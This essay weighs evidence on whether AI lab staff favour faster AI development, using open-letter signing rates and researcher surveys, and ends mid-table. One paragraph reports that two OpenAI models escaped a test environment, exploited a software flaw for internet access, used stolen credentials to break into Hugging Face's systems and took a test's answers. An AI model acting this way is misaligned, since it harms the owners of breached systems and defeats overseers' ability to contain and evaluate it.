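Meta's numbers differ, with three signers in favour and three against, or four against if LeCun counts. Meta releases models that anyone can download and modify, and many opponents thought the bill would make this too risky. An earlier letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, warned of a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. A Meta engineer could have signed the veto letter for that reason alone, without wanting AI developed faster. The veto letter also expressed support for "thoughtful regulation", and its signers ranged from an engineer at Together AI who called the bill "quite premature" to a publisher who wanted less regulation of everything.

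No group of lab employees appears to have organised its own letter against SB 1047. This is some evidence that the labs were not full of committed activists for acceleration, who would have had a cause popular in their industry, a sympathetic employer and an easy web form. It is much weaker evidence against quiet opposition. If 30 percent of a 1,400-person OpenAI had opposed the bill, that would have been 420 people, and if only one of them had signed, the other 419 would have left the argument to the company.

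## The 2026 staff letter asking for the means to slow AI

The first signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July 2026 request for tools that could slow AI development, included 330 OpenAI employees. Most of the other signers worked at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they included several people who run research at those companies. By comparison, fifteen OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047.

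The 2026 letter is the most direct evidence from any staff letter on whether lab employees oppose tools that could slow AI, and well over a thousand of them apparently don't. But about nine in ten Anthropic employees and more than nine in ten OpenAI employees didn't sign. Some signers also want AI to advance faster than it does today, so a signer can still hold some accelerationist views.

### What the signers asked for

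The signers wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. Once AI systems design their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, capabilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society might then need to slow development to gain time. But a company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

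The signers asked for the means to slow AI, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some news coverage missed this. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, opens with staff urging the government to slow AI development. Anyone relying on that story would wrongly count every signer as a critic of today's pace. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, signed but commented that the current pace wasn't dangerous yet.

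The statement is therefore evidence mostly about opposition to tools that could slow AI, and less about opposition to rules. Its signers backed the development of tools that nobody had designed, whereas supporters of SB 1047 had backed a finished bill with audits and fines. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, supported international work to define the ability to pace AI but wrote that the phrase needed much more clarity. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, also call "pacing" vague, although they take the signers' worries seriously. An employee who disliked every proposed AI law could still have signed, because the statement didn't commit signers to supporting any of them.

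### Who organised it and who could sign

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) describes their role only as support. An article on Encode AI's website identifies Guidelight's co-founders as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser. As with the SB 1047 letter, the organisers may have first approached former colleagues and safety researchers, who were unusually likely to agree.

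The reports by Nolan and The Decoder don't explain how the organisers confirmed where signers worked. The organisers did handle at least one entry personally. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon signed under a real name, and the organisers thought it would be "cooler" to print the pseudonym, according to a post reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A few false entries would hardly matter, because it would take about 56 invented Anthropic employees to raise that company's signing rate by one percentage point.

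The organisers also interpreted "employees of frontier AI companies" broadly. The list includes a consultant to Anthropic, people at Amazon and Microsoft, and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit. These entries are too few to change the overall picture.

### The number of signatures

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, of whom 267 withheld their names. Anthropic accounted for 533 signers, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191, Meta for 62 and other organizations for 18. Anthropic's share was 47 percent, although the company is smaller than OpenAI on LinkedIn's figures and far smaller than Google.

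*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the latest exact count, 1,324 signers, on 2 August. By then they included Ilya Sutskever, who had also signed the 2023 letter for Altman's return and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

The timing of the signatures helps to explain who didn't sign. About 86 percent of those on the 2 August list had arrived by the end of the first day. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) notes that Bloomberg first reported the letter was circulating, so the organisers had probably gathered many signatures before they published it. Despite wide news coverage after that, only 190 more people signed in five days.

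If most supporters who didn't sign simply hadn't heard of the statement, the publicity should have brought in a larger second wave of signatures. Lack of awareness is therefore a weaker explanation for missing signatures than it was in 2024, when few people outside the industry noticed the SB 1047 letter. The other possible explanations are disagreement, caution, indifference and procrastination.

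### What the signing rates measure

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask calculated signing rates. He searched the statement's web page for company names and divided the number of matches by the LinkedIn headcounts described earlier. He got 1,095 signers out of 26,259 employees across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or about 4 percent. The table adds other plausible headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI.

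| Company | Signers | Headcount used | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July 2026) | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,300 (company filing, September 2026) | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July 2026) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 5,800 (estimate for July 2026) | 6.0% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 4,500 (Financial Times, March 2026) | 7.8% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, July 2026) | 1.9% |

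The estimate of 5,800 assumes that OpenAI was growing at a steady percentage rate from 4,500 people in March towards its target of 8,000 in December. On the LinkedIn figures, Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. If OpenAI had 5,800 employees, the ratio falls to about 1.6. So the size of the gap depends heavily on OpenAI's headcount, which nobody outside the company knows precisely.

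The signature counts are more reliable. Searching a page for a company's name can pick up stray mentions in job titles or comments, and Trask's totals are 8 to 20 higher than those on the saved first-day list. Some of the difference may be people who signed later that evening. Using the saved list would lower every rate in the table by less than half a percentage point.

The Google rate has a more serious problem, because it appears to divide signers from all over Google by the headcount of Google DeepMind alone. Mowshowitz treats the headcount of 10,219 as DeepMind's, and it can't cover all of Google, which employs well over 100,000 people. Yet one signer is a security chief for media customers at Google Cloud. If only half of the 199 signers worked at DeepMind, its signing rate would be about 1 percent. Trask gave no rate for Meta, but one would have the same problem, since the signers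 there include a content producer and an engineer in the virtual-reality division.

The rates are probably too low for technical staff, because the headcounts include sales, legal and operations staff. Removing those employees only from the denominator would overcorrect, since the signers include recruiters, account executives and an OpenAI lawyer. If 60 percent of Anthropic's staff and 90 percent of its signers were technical, about 491 of 3,340 technical employees signed, or 14.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of everyone else. The 60 and 90 percent figures are invented, because many signers gave no job title, but they illustrate how much the rates for technical and other staff could differ when the company-wide rate is 9.8 percent.

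None of these rates shows how many staff supported the statement, for the same reason as with the SB 1047 letter. OpenAI's 3.3 percent could mean that 10 percent of staff supported it and one in three supporters signed, or that 80 percent supported it and one in 24 supporters signed.

### Did senior researchers sign more often?

Mowshowitz thinks that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed, which is clearly true at the very top. In at least three of the five main frontier labs, the top scientist signed: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive and four of its other co-founders. But executives speak partly for their companies, and we can't infer much about senior researchers in general from such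 a small group.

Below that level, job titles at OpenAI and Anthropic indicate little about seniority, because both companies use "member of technical staff" for people of very different rank. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, signed under that title.

Google's titles are more informative, because "staff" level or above marks experienced researchers there. At least 14 Google signers gave a research title at that level. If Google has about 500 such people working on frontier AI, or 5 percent of Trask's headcount, then 2.8 percent of them signed. The rate would reach 10 percent only if there were just 140 of them. Some signers left out their titles, so 14 is probably an undercount, but senior researchers at Google still don't seem to have signed in overwhelming numbers.

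Safety researchers are well represented among the signers, as The Decoder notes, but people in other roles signed too. At least six OpenAI signers work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so their job is to make AI more capable. One of them, David Clyde, wrote of being afraid of every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. The worry has evidently spread beyond the safety teams, although how far is unclear from the list.

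### The absence of xAI

Nobody on the first-day list gave xAI as an employer. If people decided independently whether to sign, this would be surprising for a company of its size. If xAI had 1,000 employees and each had a 0.5 percent chance of signing, which is far below the rate at Anthropic or OpenAI, we would expect about five signatures, and the chance of getting none would be about 0.7 percent. But employees often hear about a letter from colleagues, so zero signatures would be quite likely if nobody at xAI passed it around.

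The organisers' history with xAI may be part of the reason. According to an article on Encode AI's website, Guidelight co-wrote a letter warning investors that xAI's poor safety record posed "unpriced risks" to its parent company, SpaceX. xAI employees might well have hesitated to sign a letter from a group that had just criticised their employer to its investors. The organisers may also have had fewer contacts at xAI, since Guidelight's founders came from OpenAI.

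Departures could have mattered too. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that xAI had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. AI Directory's *Report Over 50 Employees Left SpaceXAI Since February* relays a later report that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left the merged company. Cautious employees may have been among the first to go, but there is no direct evidence of this.

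Fist and Khan write that the signers came from "every US frontier AI company". The first-day list includes no one from xAI, so either someone from xAI signed later, or they don't count xAI as a frontier company, or the claim is wrong. xAI's absence mainly means that we know even less about its employees than about those at other labs. It isn't good evidence that they are accelerationists. xAI's head of legal signed the letter supporting SB 1047 in 2024, and according to ABC7 Los Angeles, Elon Musk endorsed a proposal for an international body to set standards for new models.

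### Accelerationists could sign too

The clearest sign that the statement appealed to people with accelerationist sympathies comes from Vie McCoy of OpenAI. In the message to "my accelerationist followers" mentioned earlier, McCoy told them they were on the same side in wanting to eliminate death and disease, and promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell" of endless approvals. McCoy also hoped for a future with many artificial superintelligences, and called the statement the first letter of its kind that seemed meaningfully reasonable.

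Roon's signature is weaker evidence. Roon is a pseudonym well known to AI enthusiasts online, and Mowshowitz lists it among OpenAI's key signers. But the signature shows only that Roon supports building these tools, and a large online following doesn't show whether someone identifies with e/acc.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave the most revealing explanation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ball said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". For example, if automated research would raise the rate of progress to 100 times today's, a signer who wanted to hold it to 5 times today's would be asking for a twentyfold slowdown that still left AI advancing faster than it does now.

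That signer counts as an accelerationist if the term means wanting AI developed faster than now, but not if it means opposing tools that could slow AI. Mowshowitz thinks most signers want progress at least as fast as the statement's opponents do, and that the two groups disagree largely because they expect very different speeds if nobody intervenes. That would explain why people who sound like enthusiasts signed. If progress is about to speed up a great deal on its own, wanting it "faster than now" is also a poor test of accelerationism.

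Ball's acquaintances aren't a random sample of signers, and some other signers want something stronger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively.

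Some signers had serious reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools wouldn't be "expansive or excessive". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors pressed ahead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant only moving more research and development effort into safety, not reducing its pace.

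Of the first 1,134 signers, 70 (about 6 percent) left a comment, and they are probably the ones with the most to say. We can't infer from their comments how many signers agree with Ball and how many with Gao, but the comments do show that the signers include both people who want faster progress than today's and people who would consider a ban.

### A favourable moment to sign

A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. Nolan reports that the models found an unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of AI acceleration and says even he was rattled.

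Some employees surely signed because of the breach. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a clear warning sign in a comment. The letter may therefore show more support for slowing AI than it would have in a quieter period. But the breach can't be the whole explanation. In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, and many signers wrote about the automation of AI research, which had worried them before July.

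Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic also ran little risk of displeasing their employers. Both companies backed the statement after it went live, according to Notebookcheck. Altman told journalists the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reports. OpenAI employees who signed in 2026 were therefore agreeing with their company, unlike those who contradicted it by signing in 2024.

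This makes the increase at OpenAI hard to interpret. Its signing rate rose from about 1.1 percent in 2024 to between 3.3 and 7.8 percent. Part of that rise may reflect growing concern about AI, but the 2026 request was also milder and safer to support. If OpenAI's leaders helped write a text they could endorse themselves, that would help explain why more employees signed it.

Employer support could also explain the differences between companies. Anthropic's leaders endorsed the statement most enthusiastically, and its staff signed at the highest rate. If exactly half the staff at each company supported the statement, Trask's rates would mean that about 20 percent of supporters signed at Anthropic, 7 percent at OpenAI and 4 percent at Google. Anthropic's employees may well be more cautious than their peers, since the company has always presented itself as focused on safety, but the signing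 rates alone can't prove it.

A few people probably signed just to please their managers, especially at Anthropic. But the 267 who withheld their names couldn't have gained much favour by signing, since their managers wouldn't see that they had.

Signing was harder at Meta. The Next Web reports that on the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean abandoning "our values". Meta declined to comment on the statement to CNN. The 62 Meta employees on the first-day list, including the company's chief scientist, had little reason to expect a reward for signing, so each of their signatures is better evidence of a sincere view than one from Anthropic. But there are far too few of them to show what most Meta staff think.

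The Next Web sees a contradiction between the pacing statement and a letter from a few days earlier that supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that 235 companies signed that letter, including Nvidia and, later, OpenAI, but company signatures don't measure what employees think. The two positions are also compatible, since someone can want today's models to be freely available and still want a way to slow the automation of AI research. Open weights would make pacing harder to enforce, though, and some supporters of the letter may oppose pacing for that reason.

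### What critics said about the signers

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was far too weak. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and objected to phrases such as "may need" and "pace". He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that engineers who gave a bridge such odds of collapsing would close it immediately. He would have preferred the signers to say openly that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

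Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He believed the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could sign. If so, the wording Soares disliked also makes the signatures hard to interpret. We would know much more about what each signer wanted if the letter had asked for the option to stop.

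Other critics doubted the signers' motives. The AI Daily Brief lists charges of virtue signalling and regulatory capture (that the big labs wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors) and says they have some merit. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted in The Next Web, made a simpler complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to a chief executive such as Dario Amodei, though he could reply that his rivals would carry on without him. It makes much less sense against a junior engineer, who can quit but can't stop the company.

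Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, responded to the charge of hidden motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics prefer to look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they wrote. His word isn't proof, and he can vouch only for the people he knows. Many lab employees also own shares in their companies and would gain from rules that hurt competitors. But the statement contained no such rules, and at least one signer, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture.

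The charge matters here because an employee who signed for commercial advantage might be happy with rapid progress at his own company. If many signed for that reason, the list would contain more accelerationists than it appears to, but there is no good evidence that many did.

The economist Christian Catalini objected that China wouldn't wait if American labs slowed down. The signers had anticipated this by asking for an international effort, and several of them, including Moore and Alex Zhao of OpenAI, raised the same worry in their comments. This worry may also have kept some employees from signing. Someone who wants slower AI but thinks a deal with China is hopeless could see the letter as naive or even dangerous, and it would be a mistake to count that person as an accelerationist.

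### The letter on military uses of AI

Five months before the pacing statement, Google and OpenAI employees signed a different letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They supported Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and they urged their own companies to refuse the same uses. More than 200 people had signed by 26 February, according to Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

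Trask counted 549 signers of the pacing statement at the same two companies. If we use his LinkedIn headcounts for both letters, about 4.8 percent of staff signed the military letter and 2.7 percent signed the pacing statement. The first figure is very rough. It rises to about 7 percent if we use OpenAI's March headcount of 4,500 instead, and falls below 1 percent if we count everyone at Google. Comparing the total numbers of signers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a headcount.

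The military letter doesn't measure support for any accelerationist position. An engineer who wants AI built as fast as possible might sign it because he distrusts government power, and a colleague who wants AI to slow down might refuse because he thinks the military needs the best technology. Its signers therefore shouldn't be added to those of the pacing statement as though both groups wanted more caution about the speed of AI.

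Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon when the military letter circulated, so signing it meant opposing a deal that employers might want. Signing the pacing statement at OpenAI meant agreeing with the company. Yet more employees from the two companies combined signed the riskier military letter. Even if every OpenAI and Google employee who signed the pacing statement had also signed the military letter, roughly 400 people would have signed only the military one. Some of them had probably left by July, and others may have worked far from AI and felt that its pace was not their concern. But they had been willing to put pressure on their employers, so fear is unlikely to be the main reason they didn't sign a safer letter. Many of them may have cared less about the speed of AI than about its use in war.

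## Surveys of AI researchers in general

People sign a letter only if they agree with it, so the three main staff letters provide little evidence about the views of everyone who didn't sign. Surveys also include people who disagree. Several cover the wider field of AI research, and two of those included a direct question about how fast AI should advance. In the larger one, from 2023, 38.4 percent of respondents favoured faster progress and 34.7 percent slower. Only 15.6 percent chose "much faster", the answer closest to an accelerationist view.

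We can't apply these figures directly to lab employees, because most of the respondents probably worked elsewhere. Some differences between the two groups would make lab employees more likely to want much faster progress, and others would make them less likely. If their odds of wanting it were half those of other researchers, the share would be about 8 percent, and if the odds were double, it would be 27 percent.

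### What AI authors wanted in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. To encourage people to take part whatever their opinions, they offered $50 and kept the invitation vague about the topic.

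One question asked respondents which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

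In the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that they left out 29 people who answered "other".

The 3.7-point lead of faster over slower may be due to chance. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, also from October 2025, Katja Grace says that most questions went to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. If the pace question was one of these, at most about 1,390 people answered it, the margin of error on the lead would be at least 4.5 points, and the field could have been evenly split. The figure for "much faster" is more precise, with a margin of error of about 2 points at that sample size.

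The question measures only one of the three accelerationist positions, wanting AI developed faster, and doesn't mention the e/acc movement or any law. Respondents also had to imagine an unusual situation in which every project sped up or slowed down together. Several signers of the 2026 pacing statement worried that China would race ahead if American labs slowed down. A researcher with that worry could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose every slowdown anyone has proposed.

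Respondents also had to say what would be good for humanity, which may differ from what they wanted for themselves. An engineer might think slower AI progress would be safer for the world and still hope their company releases its next model before a share sale.

The 2023 answers are also hard to apply now because the question asked about progress relative to its "current speed." ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years. By July 2026, the signers of the pacing statement were warning that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. Someone who wanted "much faster" progress in 2023 may since have got it, and may now be content with the pace or alarmed by it.

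Dean Ball of OpenAI signed the pacing statement, but if asked this question today, he would presumably have to answer "somewhat faster" or "much faster", because the slowdown he has in mind would still leave AI moving faster than it is now.

Some respondents wanted faster progress without dismissing the risks. In the same survey, 38.4 percent wanted faster progress and 70 percent said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, so at least 8 percent must have held both views (38.4 + 70 − 100). The true overlap could be much larger. These people would count as accelerationists on the question of pace, but some might well support safety rules.

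AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but a copy of AI Impacts' blog from May 2026 doesn't list them. The 2023 answers therefore seem to be the latest available from this survey, and there are no earlier answers on pace to compare them with.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular that, for some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher takes for granted.

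The pace question doesn't require that assumption, so his objection applies to it only indirectly. If respondents had just been thinking about human extinction, they may have been more likely to choose a slower pace. People who find talk of extinction silly may also have refused to take part, and they presumably see less reason to slow AI down. Either effect would make the survey understate the share of accelerationists.

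Grace replied in the same article that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She answered critics at greater length in the AI Impacts FAQ. About 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit in protest after starting. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, both among all respondents and among those who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

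This is a good defence of the extinction estimate, but it's less reassuring about the share of researchers who want much faster progress. A median barely moves when a few percent of people are missing, but the measured size of a minority can change a lot if its members are the ones who don't respond. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that around 10 percent of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely. That would be about 1,570 people, or 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If all of them wanted much faster progress, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the true share would be about 23 percent instead of 15.6. If none of them did, it would be about 14 percent.

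Weak evidence suggests that some people declined to take part because they didn't want AI slowed. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and 12 did. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, and Grace lists advocacy for slowing AI among those consequences. Twelve people out of the tens of thousands invited are too few to show how common this motive was.

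Supporters of e/acc had a particular reason to ignore the invitation. Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, helped pay for the survey, and the founders of e/acc bonded over mocking effective altruists. Grace tried different logos on the invitations in 2022 and saw no systematic difference in response rates, which were 8 to 9 percent before reminders. But this test couldn't have detected a boycott by a small group. If 2 percent of researchers identified with e/acc and all of them refused because of a logo, a response rate of 8.5 percent would have fallen only to about 8.3.

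Industry researchers were also less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of people who had and hadn't taken part, and found that industry workers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Even if 20 percent of non-respondents worked in industry, and industry researchers were twice as likely as others to want much faster progress, correcting for the imbalance would raise the overall share who want it only from 15.6 to 16.5 percent.

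More importantly, the published results don't separate industry from academia on the question of pace. They do separate them on expectations about advanced AI, where industry respondents were slightly more hopeful. Their median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome was 12.75 percent, compared with 10 percent in academia, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both groups. This is weak evidence that industry researchers would also prefer a somewhat faster pace. The industry group includes anyone at a company who publishes AI research, so it is far broader than the frontier labs.

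### Building AGI "as fast as possible"

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, offered an answer that sounds closer to e/acc. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly those who had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts used, and estimated that 10 percent responded. He also approached PhD students, some of his LinkedIn contacts and people from the AI safety fellowship that supported his research.

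Field asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The four possible answers were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not at full speed; and "We should develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible."

The last answer, "as fast as possible", is more extreme than "much faster" in the AI Impacts survey. Someone could want progress at twice the current speed and still reject that answer, because it seems to rule out delays for safety. Like the AI Impacts question, this question measures views on pace, not on laws or the accelerationist movement.

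Field writes that safety researchers mostly favoured building AGI eventually but not soon. Industry professionals were more divided, "with 36 preferring rapid development". The 36 can't be a number of people, because industry professionals made up 16.3 percent of the sample, which would be about 18 people even if all 111 respondents had stated their occupation.

The 36 is most likely a percentage that stands for five people. This is an inference from Field's other numbers, not something he reports. He gives the occupations as 66.3 percent academic, 16.3 percent industry, 9.3 percent safety research and 8.1 percent other. The only total up to 111 that produces all four figures is 86, split into 57, 14, 8 and 7 people. That total is also plausible because only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, where the occupation question may have appeared.

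Field's table of average opinions supports the same conclusion. Industry respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and a group of 14 could have produced all nine averages. For example, one average is 2.93, which is 41 divided by 14. A group of 18 couldn't have produced it, since 52 divided by 18 is 2.89 and 53 divided by 18 is 2.94. If there were 14 industry respondents, only five of them would round to 36 percent.

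Five people out of 14 is too few to pin down a percentage. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error, gives a 95 percent interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (5/14), n is the sample size (14) and z is 1.96. The result is 0.388 ± 0.224, or roughly 16 to 61 percent. So even if these 14 people were a random sample of industry researchers, the true share could be about one in six or well over half. They weren't a random sample, since each of them chose to answer, and the interval doesn't allow for that.

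It's also unclear whether "rapid development" covers only the people who chose "as fast as possible" or also some who chose "soon". If it covers both, fewer than five may have given the accelerationist answer.

The same 14 people apparently had little against safety work. Their average agreement with the statement that it "often slows important progress and wastes time" was 1.86 out of 5, lower than the academics' 2.29. With an average that low, at most four of them can have agreed. So if five wanted to build as fast as possible, at least one of them didn't think safety work often gets in the way. That person wanted speed without opposing everything that might reduce it, though safety research is not the same as safety law.

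### Optimism and the public's view

The largest of the three surveys is the least useful for identifying accelerationists. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 54 percent of them saw more benefits than risks in AI. But researchers who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily want it to move faster.

The AI Impacts survey suggests that optimism about AI is a poor proxy for accelerationist views. In the survey, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but only 38.4 percent preferred faster progress. At least 29.9 percent of respondents must therefore have been optimists who didn't want AI to speed up. Nearly half of the optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a probability of at least 5 percent.

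The University College London figure also combines researchers of every kind, so it can't show what industry researchers think, let alone lab staff. Grace criticises the survey's methods in the AI Impacts FAQ. She puts its response rate at 4 percent, says the researchers apparently excluded 20 percent of completed surveys, and finds no report of efforts to measure how non-respondents differed. She runs a rival survey, so she has an interest in the comparison, but a 4 percent response rate leaves more room for self-selection than a 15 percent rate.

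AI researchers seem more in favor of fast AI progress than the public. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, only 8 percent of US adults said AI was developing too slowly. The closest figure for researchers is nearly five times as high: the 38.4 percent who preferred somewhat or much faster progress. The two are comparable because anyone who finds AI too slow presumably wants it to speed up at least somewhat.

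Some of the gap is probably due to timing. The researchers answered three years earlier, when AI was less advanced, and they might be less eager for speed now. They also came from all over the world, and they answered a question about humanity's future, not about whether AI was moving too slowly. But the gap is large enough that I doubt these differences explain all of it. People who choose a career in AI presumably like the technology more than most people do.

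This pattern doesn't necessarily mean that lab staff, who are even closer to the technology, want even more speed. In the pacing statement, more than a thousand lab employees, including people whose job is to make models more capable, asked for the means to slow AI. Working closely with AI may make people enthusiastic about it up to a point and then start to worry them.

### How lab staff differ from other researchers

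Even a perfect survey of AI authors would leave out much of a frontier lab's workforce. AI Impacts invited people who had published papers, which excludes most recruiters, account managers and lawyers, as well as engineers whose companies keep their work secret. It isn't obvious whether the people left out want AI development to go faster or slower.

Pay probably makes lab staff more accelerationist than academics. A professor's salary doesn't depend on how soon OpenAI releases its next model, but an OpenAI employee's shares might lose value if a law delayed it. This incentive should increase opposition to rules at least as much as the desire for speed, because a rule can hurt one company's sales even if the field keeps advancing. But an employee of a leading lab might gain from a slowdown that stopped rivals from catching up, and someone who has already sold millions of dollars in shares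 has less to lose from a delay.

Researchers who think AI is already moving too fast are less likely to take a job that speeds it up, so we would expect the labs to attract more enthusiasts than universities do. But some people join a lab because they are worried about AI and want to make the most powerful models safer, which is probably most common at Anthropic. Recruitment could therefore raise the accelerationist share at one company and lower it at another, and an average across the labs would hide both effects.

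Lab staff can also see what unreleased models do, which I expect makes them more cautious on the whole than academics who have used only the public versions. According to the Axios report described earlier, many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their best unreleased models.

The surveys give some support to the idea that people who have engaged more with questions about advanced AI worry more about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 percent to human extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought about them little. Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think others overstate catastrophic risks. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different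 goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

Neither result proves that knowledge makes people cautious. As Grace and colleagues point out, people who think a lot about a topic may do so because it already worries them. Inside information could also make people less cautious. An employee who watches a model help design a promising drug might become impatient for the next model, and someone who knows how carefully colleagues test a model may worry less about its release.

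The same answer can also mean different things from researchers who expect different futures. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found in its interviews that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab researchers. An academic who expects AI progress to continue at today's rate and answers "somewhat faster" wants to speed it up, but a lab employee who, like Ball, expects a much sharper acceleration could give the same answer while wanting progress to be slower than they expect.

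None of these surveys measures how large the differences are, but we can see how much they would matter. The table starts from the AI Impacts results and shows the share of lab staff who would want faster progress if their odds of giving that answer were half, the same as or twice those of the authors surveyed. (The odds are the share who gave the answer divided by the share who didn't.)

| Preferred pace | Half the odds | Same odds | Twice the odds |
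|---|---|---|---|
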